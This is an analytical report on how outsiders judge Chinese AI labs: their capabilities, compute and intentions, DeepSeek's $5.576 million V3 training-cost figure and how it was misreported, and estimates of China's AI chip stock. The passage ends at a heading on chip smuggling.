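# How outsiders assess Chinese AI labs

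## What outsiders can and cannot see of Chinese AI labs

Chinese AI labs are the startups and company research teams in China that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations that develop powerful models and release them openly. Foreign governments study these labs to set trade and security policy, investors to price shares, and businesses to decide whether to build on a Chinese model. Almost none of them can see a lab's internal records, so they rely on what the labs publish, what other people report and what they can test themselves. They have often misjudged the labs. In July 2026, the Beijing startup Moonshot AI released a model close to the best American ones, at least six months earlier than many observers had expected. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot,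 Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reported that Dario Amodei, who heads the American lab Anthropic, was among those observers.

### The labs

*What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six of the most notable Chinese companies, and the same six appear in most foreign assessments.

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, and Liang Wenfeng has run DeepSeek since then. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, set off a sell-off of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which had the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in US stock market history. DeepSeek took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7 billion and Liang kept control, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). Moonshot, which Yang Zhilin founded, makes the Kimi models.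 Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, makes the GLM models and sells mostly to businesses and state bodies. MiniMax earns most of its money from consumer apps, such as the companion chatbot Talkie, and earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China. Qwen is the model team of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Seed is the model team of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, whose chatbot Doubao is the most popular in China.

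How much outsiders can learn about a lab depends heavily on its legal form. Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and must publish accounts. DeepSeek and Moonshot are private. Qwen and Seed are parts of much larger companies, so even the parent's full accounts would not show what the team spends.

### Weights, compute, export controls and distillation

A language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so outsiders can run and test it themselves. With a closed model, users send questions to the developer's servers and get back answers. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that open-weight models are less open than open-source ones, since a lab can publish the weights and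 keep the training data and development history private. A lab may also release the weights later than the model itself. Willison (2026) noted that Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Until a lab releases the weights, outsiders can test such a model only as paying customers.

Compute is the computing power a lab can use to train and run models, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into a common unit. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip in 8-bit arithmetic, and a B300-equivalent (B300e) is the same measure based on Nvidia's newer and faster B300. Peak speed leaves out a good deal, including the time engineers must spend adapting models when a lab moves to Chinese chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes this work,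 based on what people said at a Shanghai AI conference in July.

US export controls, in force since October 2022 and revised several times, limit which AI chips companies may sell to China. They are the main reason compute is scarce there. They are also the main reason it is hard to count, because labs that get around the controls don't want to reveal it.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, with or without the owner's permission. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from Interconnects, an American newsletter on language models, separates this loose sense from the technical one of 2015. In the technical sense, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model gives to each possible output. In the loose sense, a lab collects answers from a stronger model, usually through its paid interface, and trains its own model to predict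 them. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges this, but accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Anthropic's model Claude through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

### Three questions

Someone assessing a Chinese lab may want to know what its models can do, what resources it has, or what it intends. People shift from one of these questions to another without noticing, and evidence about one seldom supports conclusions about another.

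Capability is the easiest thing to check, because a tester can give a Chinese and an American model the same tasks and compare the results. Analysts often express the difference as a capability gap, the number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best US ones. The labs' own scores should be checked independently. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unit of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models, found that many leading models perform differently under independent testing than in their developers' reports. Meinhardt and colleagues, who noted this finding, also warned that developers can game public leaderboards.

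Outsiders can infer little about a lab's resources from a good test score. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, a model near the frontier, but stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it had too few chips to meet demand. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US Congress that Chinese labs stay close behind American ones probably through a mixture of more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing power overseas and distillation. Each of these would imply a different stock of hardware, and a good test score is compatible with all of them. Ranking labs by income can also miss strong models. Zhipu had revenue of just $106 million in 2025, yet Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*, reported that its GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to reach the top three worldwide on a major benchmark.

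Intentions are the hardest for outsiders to see. For example, outsiders often treat the decision to publish weights as evidence of Chinese strategy, and they explain it in different ways. Luong (2026) wrote in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that China had opted to go "all in" on open source, and described a loop in which wide adoption leads to better models and then to more adoption. The American researcher Nathan Lambert toured the labs in spring 2026 and came away thinking that there was "no master plan". Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* attributes openness mostly to practical motives, such as feedback from developers. Chan told Scientific American that a lab short of chips gains when other companies host its model on their own chips. These accounts can all be partly true, and examining the weights would not help anyone choose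 between them.

Conclusions about Chinese intentions also depend on whose intentions are being assessed. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work people do. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for it, though DeepSeek and Alibaba talk of doing so. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeated the aim to investors several times in May 2026. One of Moonshot's technical staff told a visitor that AGI was simply the point at which AI could do his job as well as he could. A reader in Washington who takes "AGI" to mean what it does in San Francisco is mirror-imaging, which means assuming that another actor has the goals and reasoning one would have in its place.

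Evidence on intentions sometimes conflicts. In July 2026, lab leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressured them to stop publishing weights. The same month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Beijing was considering limits on exports of advanced models. Graylin offered three possible explanations: the labs did not yet know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned limits were narrower than a general move to closed weights. He did not choose among them, which seems right given the evidence he had.

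### The evidence and the people who produce it

| Evidence | What it can show | Who produces it | What the producer gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | What a model can do, its size and design. Not its training data, cost or chips | The lab | Users, feedback, reputation, free hosting by others |
| Technical papers | Methods, and sometimes the chips and hours behind one training run | The lab's researchers | Standing among peers, new recruits, a say in which costs get a mention |
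| Filings (prospectuses, annual reports, company registers) | Revenue, losses, owners, major risks | Companies, under a legal duty | Permission to raise money or do business |
| Job ads | Skills, sites and hardware the lab wants. Rarely quantities | The lab's recruiters | Suitable applicants |
| Interviews and lab visits | Stated aims, working habits, what staff worry about | Founders, staff and the visitors who write it up | Good publicity for the host, access for the guest |
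| Leaks | Sums, plans and disputes before any announcement | Insiders, investors or rivals, through reporters | Influence over a deal or a policy; an exclusive for the outlet |
| Chinese press | Local detail, changes in company registers, the official line | Commercial and state outlets | Readers; for state outlets, a picture of national progress |
| Trade data | How many chips move or sell. Seldom which lab uses them | Customs offices, market research firms | Tax and statistics; paying clients |
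| Government statements | Official aims, and at times test results or intelligence | Chinese and foreign governments | Support for a policy |

A prospectus, in the third row, is the disclosure document a company must publish before it sells shares on a stock exchange. Filings deserve more trust than most of the list because a false statement in one can bring legal trouble. Labs have a weaker reason to make their job ads accurate, which is that misdescribing the work attracts the wrong applicants. So when ByteDance advertises for an engineer to speed up its models with Nvidia's CUDA software, it is fair to conclude that ByteDance runs models on Nvidia chips. Wu and colleagues found no figures for how many chips it uses. They also found nothing on whether the labs rent computing power abroad, which is what people who work on export controls most want to know.

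Outsiders can also misread technical disclosures by taking a true statement about one model as a statement about the whole lab. Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists several models whose makers announced that they had trained them on Chinese chips, including Zhipu's image generator GLM-Image. GLM-Image has 16 billion parameters, which Wu and colleagues guess is 10 to 100 times smaller than Zhipu's largest models. They think Chinese labs still rarely use domestic chips for the main training of large models. Trade data don't describe individual labs either. Chan cited an estimate by the research firm IDC that domestic chips made up nearly 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, but a market share does not show who bought the chips or what for.

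Visits give outsiders a feel for the labs that documents can't, but the hosts are also performing for their visitors. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, written after the same tour that Lambert joined, warns that the hosts were doing their best to make a good impression. The *Beijing News* quoted an unnamed source who called the exchange a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Lambert wrote that he had heard nothing but respect among rival labs. Someone who said they worked at one of them replied under his article that tribalism was real, and that people had probably not wanted to show it to a visitor. Lambert also publicly corrected his explanation of why researchers were reluctant to discuss social questions. He had first put it down to humility, then decided that the system they grew up in had a part in it.

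State media are the easiest sources to discount, since their purpose is fairly open. DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all announced products on one Friday in July 2026. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, presented the launches as a period of concentrated breakthroughs. The launches were real, but that description is a judgement, and it suits the publisher.

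### Originals, translations and reports of translations

A primary source is the original material, such as a register entry, a transcript or a model's weights. Translating a text requires choices. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), for instance, covers both "safety" and "security", and a translator into English usually has to pick one. A report based on a translation is further from the source, because its writer has worked only from the English and cannot tell which choices the translator made.

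The language of a page is a poor guide to where it stands in this chain, as coverage of DeepSeek's second funding round shows. Early in October 2026, reports disagreed on the round's size. Peng's digest *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026), which an AI agent largely drafted and Peng then checked, cited at least $12 billion from one English-language report, as much as $15 billion from another, and a "¥100 billion-class" round from Chinese outlets. Later that month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* gave details that the American outlet had obtained privately. The Phoenix news portal (凤凰网) then carried *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), whose title refers to newly exposed details of Liang's funding. This article is a Chinese rendering of the American report, though it looks like a local source, and anyone who cited both would be counting one leak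 twice.

The rendering's opening is also ambiguous about the amount invested. It names Tencent and the battery maker CATL as the main investors and says "the two" put in 10 billion yuan, which could mean together or each. Figures further down point to 10 billion each, so an English summary based only on the opening could easily halve the total.

DeepSeek registered the round on 17 November. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地*, a short Chinese news item, 31 investors hold 17.265% of DeepSeek through a single partnership, and Tencent's share of that partnership is 9.57%. Ten billion yuan is about 9.5% of the reported total of 105.5 billion, so the register confirms the leak that Tencent put in 10 billion on its own. But the register can also be misread, because it lists Tencent's contribution as only 329 million yuan, about a thirtieth of the reported investment. This is presumably because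 it records nominal capital in the partnership and not the price of the stake.

The same arithmetic helps in assessing a looser claim by Graylin, who wrote after the July conference that DeepSeek was "partially state-owned". *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026), another Chinese news report, from 东方财富网, gives register data showing that the national AI fund held about 0.28% of the company at the time. According to The Information, state investors later supplied about 27% of the second round, which works out to a little under 5% of DeepSeek. The phrase was accurate before and after that round, but readers who didn't see the numbers would probably imagine a much larger stake. Such checks require someone who can read the register, and foreigners have lost access to a number of Chinese databases since 2023.

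A claim can change even within one article. 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site about how the labs pay for their growth, draws on widely circulated minutes of a meeting between Liang and investors. In the body of the article, Liang hopes to spend the money within half a year, if possible. In the list of key points at the top, this becomes a plan by DeepSeek to spend 50 billion yuan in half a year, with no mention of the minutes.

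## DeepSeek's 5.6 million dollar training figure

People also dropped the qualifications when they repeated the best-known number about any Chinese lab. DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. A month later, people were quoting this as the cost of a different model, R1, or even as the whole company's budget. Others looked at estimates of how many chips DeepSeek had and decided the figure was a lie.

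### The sum

DeepSeek calculated the figure by multiplying the GPU-hours used to train V3 by a price of $2 per GPU-hour. A GPU-hour is one chip (a GPU) working for one hour. The training ran on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the first US export controls. Pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, took 2.664 million GPU-hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant, took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or $5.576 million.

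The $2 is an assumed rental price. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres. So the $5.576 million is probably not an amount anyone paid. Other prices would also have been reasonable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used a range of $1.50 to $3 for similar estimates, which would put V3 between $4.2 million and $8.4 million.

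Straight after giving the total, DeepSeek wrote that it included "only the official training of DeepSeek-V3". The total left out earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a model to see what it contributes. Heim and Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk in January 2025, listed staff time, data and infrastructure among the other missing costs.

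The $10,000 listed for post-training has a less obvious gap. DeepSeek wrote that it had distilled reasoning ability into V3 from a model in the R1 series, which it had not yet released, but the table has no line for training that model.

### How V3's cost became R1's

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It built R1 by further training V3's base model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek did not disclose the cost of this further training at the time, so anyone looking for R1's cost had only V3's figure to use.

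People were already repeating the number with less of its context. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* reproduces an anonymous post, supposedly by a Meta employee, that mentions an unknown Chinese company with a "5.5 million training budget". On 27 January, McKenna's (2025) Fortune article *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million. This was 3% to 5% of what OpenAI had reportedly spent on o1, its own reasoning model. That evening, McKenna's *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* named the model as R1 and attributed the claim to DeepSeek. Both the two-month timeline and the cost came from the V3 report.

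Zvi Mowshowitz, in *DeepSeek: Lemon, It's Wednesday* (2025), complained that people were equating the direct compute cost of V3 with the full cost of creating R1. The defence entrepreneur Palmer Luckey had called the number bogus and a Chinese psychological operation. Mowshowitz disagreed, writing that "we mostly did this to ourselves". That seems fair, since DeepSeek had stated next to the total that it excluded other costs.

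Nvidia's shares fell 17% on 27 January, wiping out roughly $600 billion of market value. McKenna reported that the chipmaker Broadcom lost over 19% and Constellation Energy, a power company, lost 20%. The fall in power companies' shares suggests that investors feared cheaper training would reduce demand for AI infrastructure in general, including both chips and electricity.

The $5.576 million figure alone can't explain the fall in Nvidia's shares, because it had been public for a month. R1 was newer, performed about as well as o1 on the benchmarks for which both had scores, and was much cheaper to use. In *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, compared DeepSeek's price of $2.20 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) with OpenAI's $60. DeepSeek's free app had also overtaken ChatGPT in downloads on Apple's App Store. Amodei,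 in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, called the fall baffling. He argued that when training gets cheaper, labs spend the same money or more on better models, because better models are worth so much. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, and he wrote the essay mainly to defend export controls.

On the day of the crash, hedge fund manager Gavin Baker quoted on X DeepSeek's statement of what the figure excluded, and McKenna's article that evening included it. Some later writing still left it out. *LLMs4All* (2025), an academic review, compared V3's $5.6 million with an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. This may be a fair comparison of two training runs, but the review doesn't mention that the V3 figure covers only one run.

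Amodei offered a closer comparison, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before he wrote his essay in January 2025. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the US models on the same curve. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the US models. These are his own estimates, and he judged V3 to be weaker partly from Anthropic's internal tests. But his conclusion that V3 was cheaper by much less than the headlines implied depends only on the Sonnet figure.

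### Fifty thousand chips

The opposite error began before the crash. On 23 January Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told CNBC at Davos that China had more H100s than people thought. McKenna quoted his claim that DeepSeek had "about 50,000 H100s" and could not discuss them because of export controls. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Wang presented the number as his understanding and gave no source in the remarks McKenna quoted. He also had a commercial interest in the subject because Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta, as Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S* (2025) noted.

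Several people repeated the figure of 50,000 chips but named different types. Heim and Huang mentioned a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s. Amodei had said 50,000 H100s in interviews, then corrected himself in a footnote to his essay, explaining that the reporting was about Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, H800 and H20.

Patel and colleagues estimated on 31 January that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, but warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They put the H100s and H800s at about 10,000 each and wrote that DeepSeek had ordered many more H20s. *Worth Knowing*, a newsletter from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, cited Patel for a lower figure of at least 20,000 Hopper chips, split evenly between H100s and H800s. The other 30,000 were presumably H20s, some of which may not have arrived.

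The type of chip affects both what DeepSeek could do and whether it broke US rules. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, but an H20 is much less useful for training. The rules had never allowed H100s to go to China. H800s could be sold there until October 2023, and H20s still could be in January 2025. Gregory Allen, a policy analyst, told Congress that Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion in roughly the year when H800s were legal. DeepSeek could easily have bought thousands of H800s openly. If Patel's estimate is right, only the 10,000 H100s would have to be explained by smuggling or something else.

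Patel and colleagues also estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million for running them. They called the $6 million headline wrong, and compared it to presenting one part from a product's bill of materials as the whole cost. In a passage that mjtsai (2025) reposted under the title *DeepSeek's True Training Cost*, Anton Shilov wrote that the estimate undermined the idea that DeepSeek had invested dramatically less than the industry's leaders. This is a reasonable point about the company's total investment, but it doesn't change what the V3 run cost. Second Thoughts, under the heading "Maybe they cheated a bit?", pointed out that 50,000 H100s would be more than 25 times the computing capacity DeepSeek "claimed to have used". DeepSeek had only claimed to use 2,048 chips for one model, which is consistent with owning more.

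Patel's $1.6 billion estimate for servers and DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for training V3 can both be right. Fifty thousand chips running all year supply 438 million GPU-hours, and the V3 run would use about 0.6% of them. The rest could go to experiments, to answering users' questions and to the trading business of High-Flyer, which Patel and colleagues believed shared the chips. Their estimate comes to about $32,000 per chip, so buying 2,048 chips with their servers would cost roughly $65 million, but DeepSeek counted only about 57 days of use. The rental price of $2 an hour is not suspiciously low either, since recovering $32,000 at that rate would take nearly two years of constant use, even ignoring electricity.

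There is also some evidence that DeepSeek did train V3 on H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, made up of many smaller networks, called experts, only a few of which are used for each token. The experts are on different chips, so the chips must constantly send each other data. Epoch AI estimated that the first transfer to the experts alone would take over 11 days if all the data went through the slower network between servers. The return transfers and the rest of the training calculation would add to this, so communication alone could take longer than the whole 55-day run.

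DeepSeek avoided this by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping more of the traffic inside each server. The company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that the H800's links within a server carry 400 gigabytes a second, against 900 for the unrestricted chip. DeepSeek therefore avoided tensor parallelism, a common way of splitting each calculation among chips, because it depends on those links. Willison (2025) quoted the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that V3's design decisions only make sense for a lab limited to H800s. This is a good argument that the V3 run used H800s, but DeepSeek could also have had H100s and used them for something else.

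### The cost ladder

People who disagreed about DeepSeek's costs were often talking about different things. It helps to arrange the costs as a ladder:

1. the final training run
2. failed runs and experiments
3. staff and data
4. the hardware a lab owns

In September 2025, *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which gave a second cost figure that covers only GPU time. DeepSeek had first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. It then trained R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours, and spent 5,000 GPU-hours creating example answers to train on. This comes to 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Adding the $5.6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on, brings the total to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek had also tried the method on a smaller model using older A100 chips, but the paper's cost table leaves out that trial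 because it counts only H800 time.

Some news reports then repeated January's mistake. ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* compared the $294,000 with Amodei's projection that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. The Daily Star's *DeepSeek spent $294,000 to train its popular AI model* described the 80-hour run, which accounts for only about $82,000 of the total. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly reported that the $294,000 came on top of about $6 million for the base model.

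DeepSeek did not say in either paper how much it spent on research and development compute, but other companies' spending offers a basis for an estimate. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final training runs with a company's total spending on research and development compute. The final runs made up 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Zhipu and 22.6% at MiniMax. If V3 and R1 together took a similar share, the research and development compute behind them would have cost between $26 million and $61 million. This is a rough guess based on uncertain estimates for three companies, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if its video models are excluded. Baker said a lab could do a $6 million run if it had already spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" on research. That is possible if he meant all of DeepSeek's earlier work, but the ratios suggest a smaller sum for these two models.

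Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek had about 150 employees and had allegedly offered promising candidates salaries of more than $1.3 million. Five people on that salary would cost more in a year than the $5.6 million given for V3's training run.

| Rung | Published figure | What it covers | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run | $5.576 million | V3 | DeepSeek |
| Final run | $294,000 | R1, on top of V3 | DeepSeek |
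| Final run | About $1 million | R1, on top of V3; an estimate from January 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Final run | A few tens of millions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Amodei |
| Failed runs and experiments | Low millions, perhaps $10 million | Developing R1 once V3 existed, including the final run | Mowshowitz, cited by Second Thoughts |
| Failed runs and experiments | Hundreds of millions | Research before a $6 million run | Baker |
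| Staff and data | No total | Some salary offers allegedly above $1.3 million | Patel and colleagues |
| Hardware owned | More than $500 million | Chips bought over the company's history | Patel and colleagues |
| Hardware owned | About $1 billion | 50,000 Hopper chips | Amodei |
| Hardware owned | $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate | All servers, shared with High-Flyer | Patel and colleagues |

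These cost figures overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. A lab that owns its chips uses them for both experiments and final runs, so adding a rental price for each run to the cost of the chips would count the same hardware twice. Comparisons work best between figures of the same kind. It is fair to compare the training cost of V3 with that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or DeepSeek's chip fleet with another lab's, but not the cost of V3's final run with the billions that American labs spend in total.

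### What outsiders have confirmed

The size of V3 is the easiest part to check, because DeepSeek published the weights. Epoch AI worked out from the model's configuration file that the experts alone contain about 653 billion parameters, which fits the stated total of 671 billion. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token.

Epoch AI then tested whether the reported hours were enough. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, so 37 billion active parameters and the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To finish in 2.664 million GPU-hours, the chips would need to average about 23% of their top speed. That is low, and Epoch AI wrote that the real puzzle was why the run had been so expensive. It had assumed the slower of two versions of the H800. DeepSeek later wrote that it uses the faster one, which would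 bring the figure down to about 17%. With either version, the reported hours were more than enough for the run DeepSeek described.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) reached a similar result without relying on DeepSeek's token count. It estimated the amount of training text from a rule of thumb, about 20 tokens per parameter, and predicted 2.5 million GPU-hours. The rule comes from models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, so the close match may be partly luck. The predicted cost was only $2.9 million, because the calculation assumed a lower price for computing.

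*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) collects several training runs of a similar size reported by other developers. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss took 2.1 million H100-hours. Apertus-70B, a Swiss model, took about 6 million hours on H200s, a later Hopper chip. It trained on about as many tokens as V3 but uses all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, nearly twice as many as V3 uses. It should therefore need about twice as many GPU-hours. Engineers can also measure how fast V3's design trains on their own machines, and *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives settings for this on H100s and newer chips. Such a benchmark can test whether DeepSeek's speed was plausible, but it can't show how long DeepSeek's run lasted.

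The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reported that Nvidia supported part of DeepSeek's account of its hardware, confirming that the H800s arrived before the restrictions took effect. Nvidia is not a neutral source, because it would have been in trouble if they had arrived later.

Amodei pointed out that outsiders can verify a model's size but not how many tokens it was trained on, and both Epoch AI's check and DeepSeek's total depend on that number. If DeepSeek had secretly used twice as many tokens at the same speed, the run would have cost about $11 million. That would be a serious misstatement, but still a tiny fraction of what the fleet cost. Outsiders also have only DeepSeek's word that it trained V3 without repeating part of the run, and that the run used no other chips.

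The same is true of R1's 147,000 GPU-hours. *Nature*'s reviewers examined the paper, but peer review doesn't normally involve auditing a company's computer logs. If DeepSeek's figure is right, Epoch AI's earlier estimate of $1 million was more than three times too high. Epoch AI had warned that it didn't know how many problems the model attempted at each step, and that this alone could make its estimate too high by a factor of two. Patel and colleagues had guessed that DeepSeek left out R1's figure because it would reveal more chips than the company admitted to having. The figure DeepSeek later published was for 512 chips, a quarter of the number used for V3. This doesn't support their guess, but it can't disprove it either, because DeepSeek supplied the number.

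The estimates of DeepSeek's chip fleet are no better supported. Patel and colleagues presented theirs as a belief. The 10,000 H100s in it matter most for export controls. DeepSeek's training figures can't confirm or refute these estimates, and analysts have kept trying to count its chips by other means.

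## Counting the chips Chinese labs can use

Outsiders have no list of the chips that any Chinese lab owns or rents, so most estimates start with the whole country. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), Aqib Zakaria added up every chip he could trace and estimated a national total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents. He was 90% confident that the true figure was between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Google alone has around 5 million.

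### Adding up the supply

| How China gets the chips | H100e | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Revenue that Nvidia and AMD report |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Indictments, news reports |
| Chinese chipmakers | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports, Epoch AI's data |
| Renting from clouds abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Tender documents, reports on data centres |

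Zakaria was most confident about the legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies. H20s, which Nvidia designed for China after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, make up almost half of that total. He used data from Epoch AI, which estimates Nvidia's sales to China from the revenue Nvidia reports there. Its estimate for the H20 is 1,495,352 chips, which is much more precise than the method justifies.

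An H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second and an H100 can do 1,979 trillion, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 of an H100. The 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100e. Zakaria counted each of the 116,000 H800s sold in China as a whole H100e, because an H800 is slower than an H100 only in its links to other chips.

Among the Chinese chipmakers, Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. Most of that came from 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, each worth about 0.77 of an H100. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they add only 70,500 H100e. The number of chips is fairly well supported here too. Zakaria was less sure that they perform as well as their makers state, because the conversion uses the speed on the specification sheet and ignores software. He also made no deduction for chips that have burnt out.

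### Chips abroad

Rented chips are the largest item in the count and have the weakest evidence. Zakaria estimated them with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input and records the spread of results. His inputs included the possible sizes of a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, and of Tencent and Alibaba projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. He also added a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. The range of the result therefore largely reflects the ranges he chose. He asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

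Zakaria thought that labs probably couldn't use these chips for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A commenter disagreed and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. The commenter seems to be right about latency, because chips used for training must exchange data with each other quickly but need little contact with an office in Beijing.

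Renting chips was generally legal when Zakaria made his count. In August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that a US agency was mapping how Chinese firms rented them. The US government then closed the loophole in November with a rule described in *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group's analysis of US technology controls. Labs can lose access to rented chips when the rules change, though they keep the chips they own, so Zakaria's total may already be out of date as a measure of what Chinese labs can use.

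### Working backwards from demand

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino started from demand instead. He estimated how much computing China's AI services and training runs require, then how many chips China would need to supply it. He also arrived at 2.8 million H100e, and he and Zakaria didn't compare their numbers until both had finished.

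He started with inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. He estimated that chatbots, business software, recommendation feeds, video generation, surveillance and other uses need 237,000 H100e running continuously. Business customers account for about 50,000 of these, based on his assumption that Chinese companies use about 40% as much as American ones. About 300 million casual users need only about 1,000. If inference chips are busy 55% of the time, as he assumed, China would need 431,000 H100e for inference.

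For training, Corvino started with the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. He multiplied this by 1.5 because he suspected that Chinese labs under-report their compute, although the reported hours were more than enough for the run DeepSeek described. He then allowed for several runs a year at the biggest labs, fewer at others, and a lot of experiments. This came to 298 million H100e-hours a year, or 128,000 H100e if training chips are used four months a year and are busy 80% of that time. Adding inference brings the total to about 558,000 H100e.

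Corvino got from 558,000 to 2.8 million chips by assuming that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, with the others in transit, newly installed or in reserve, and dividing by that percentage. He based the percentage on conversations and on a range that other people had proposed. Using 30% would have given 1.9 million, and using 10% would have given 5.6 million. About four fifths of his total therefore comes from this assumption rather than from workloads he identified.

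He also seems to have counted some idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for requests or sitting unused between training runs. The average number in use at any moment would be 237,000 for inference plus about 34,000 for training, which is 298 million hours spread over a year. Dividing that sum by 20% gives only about 1.4 million H100e.

It also isn't clear which of Zakaria's figures Corvino's should match. Corvino described his result as China's chip stock and applied the 20% to every chip China has ever purchased. Rented chips in Malaysia don't belong in that stock, and without them Zakaria's count falls to about 1.8 million. But some of the workloads Corvino counted probably run on rented chips.

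The match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks. Both ranges are wide enough for the medians to coincide by luck, and Corvino acknowledged that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The demand estimate can still help rule out extremes. If his workload estimates are roughly right, China could hardly run them on 200,000 H100e.

### Estimating what smugglers brought in

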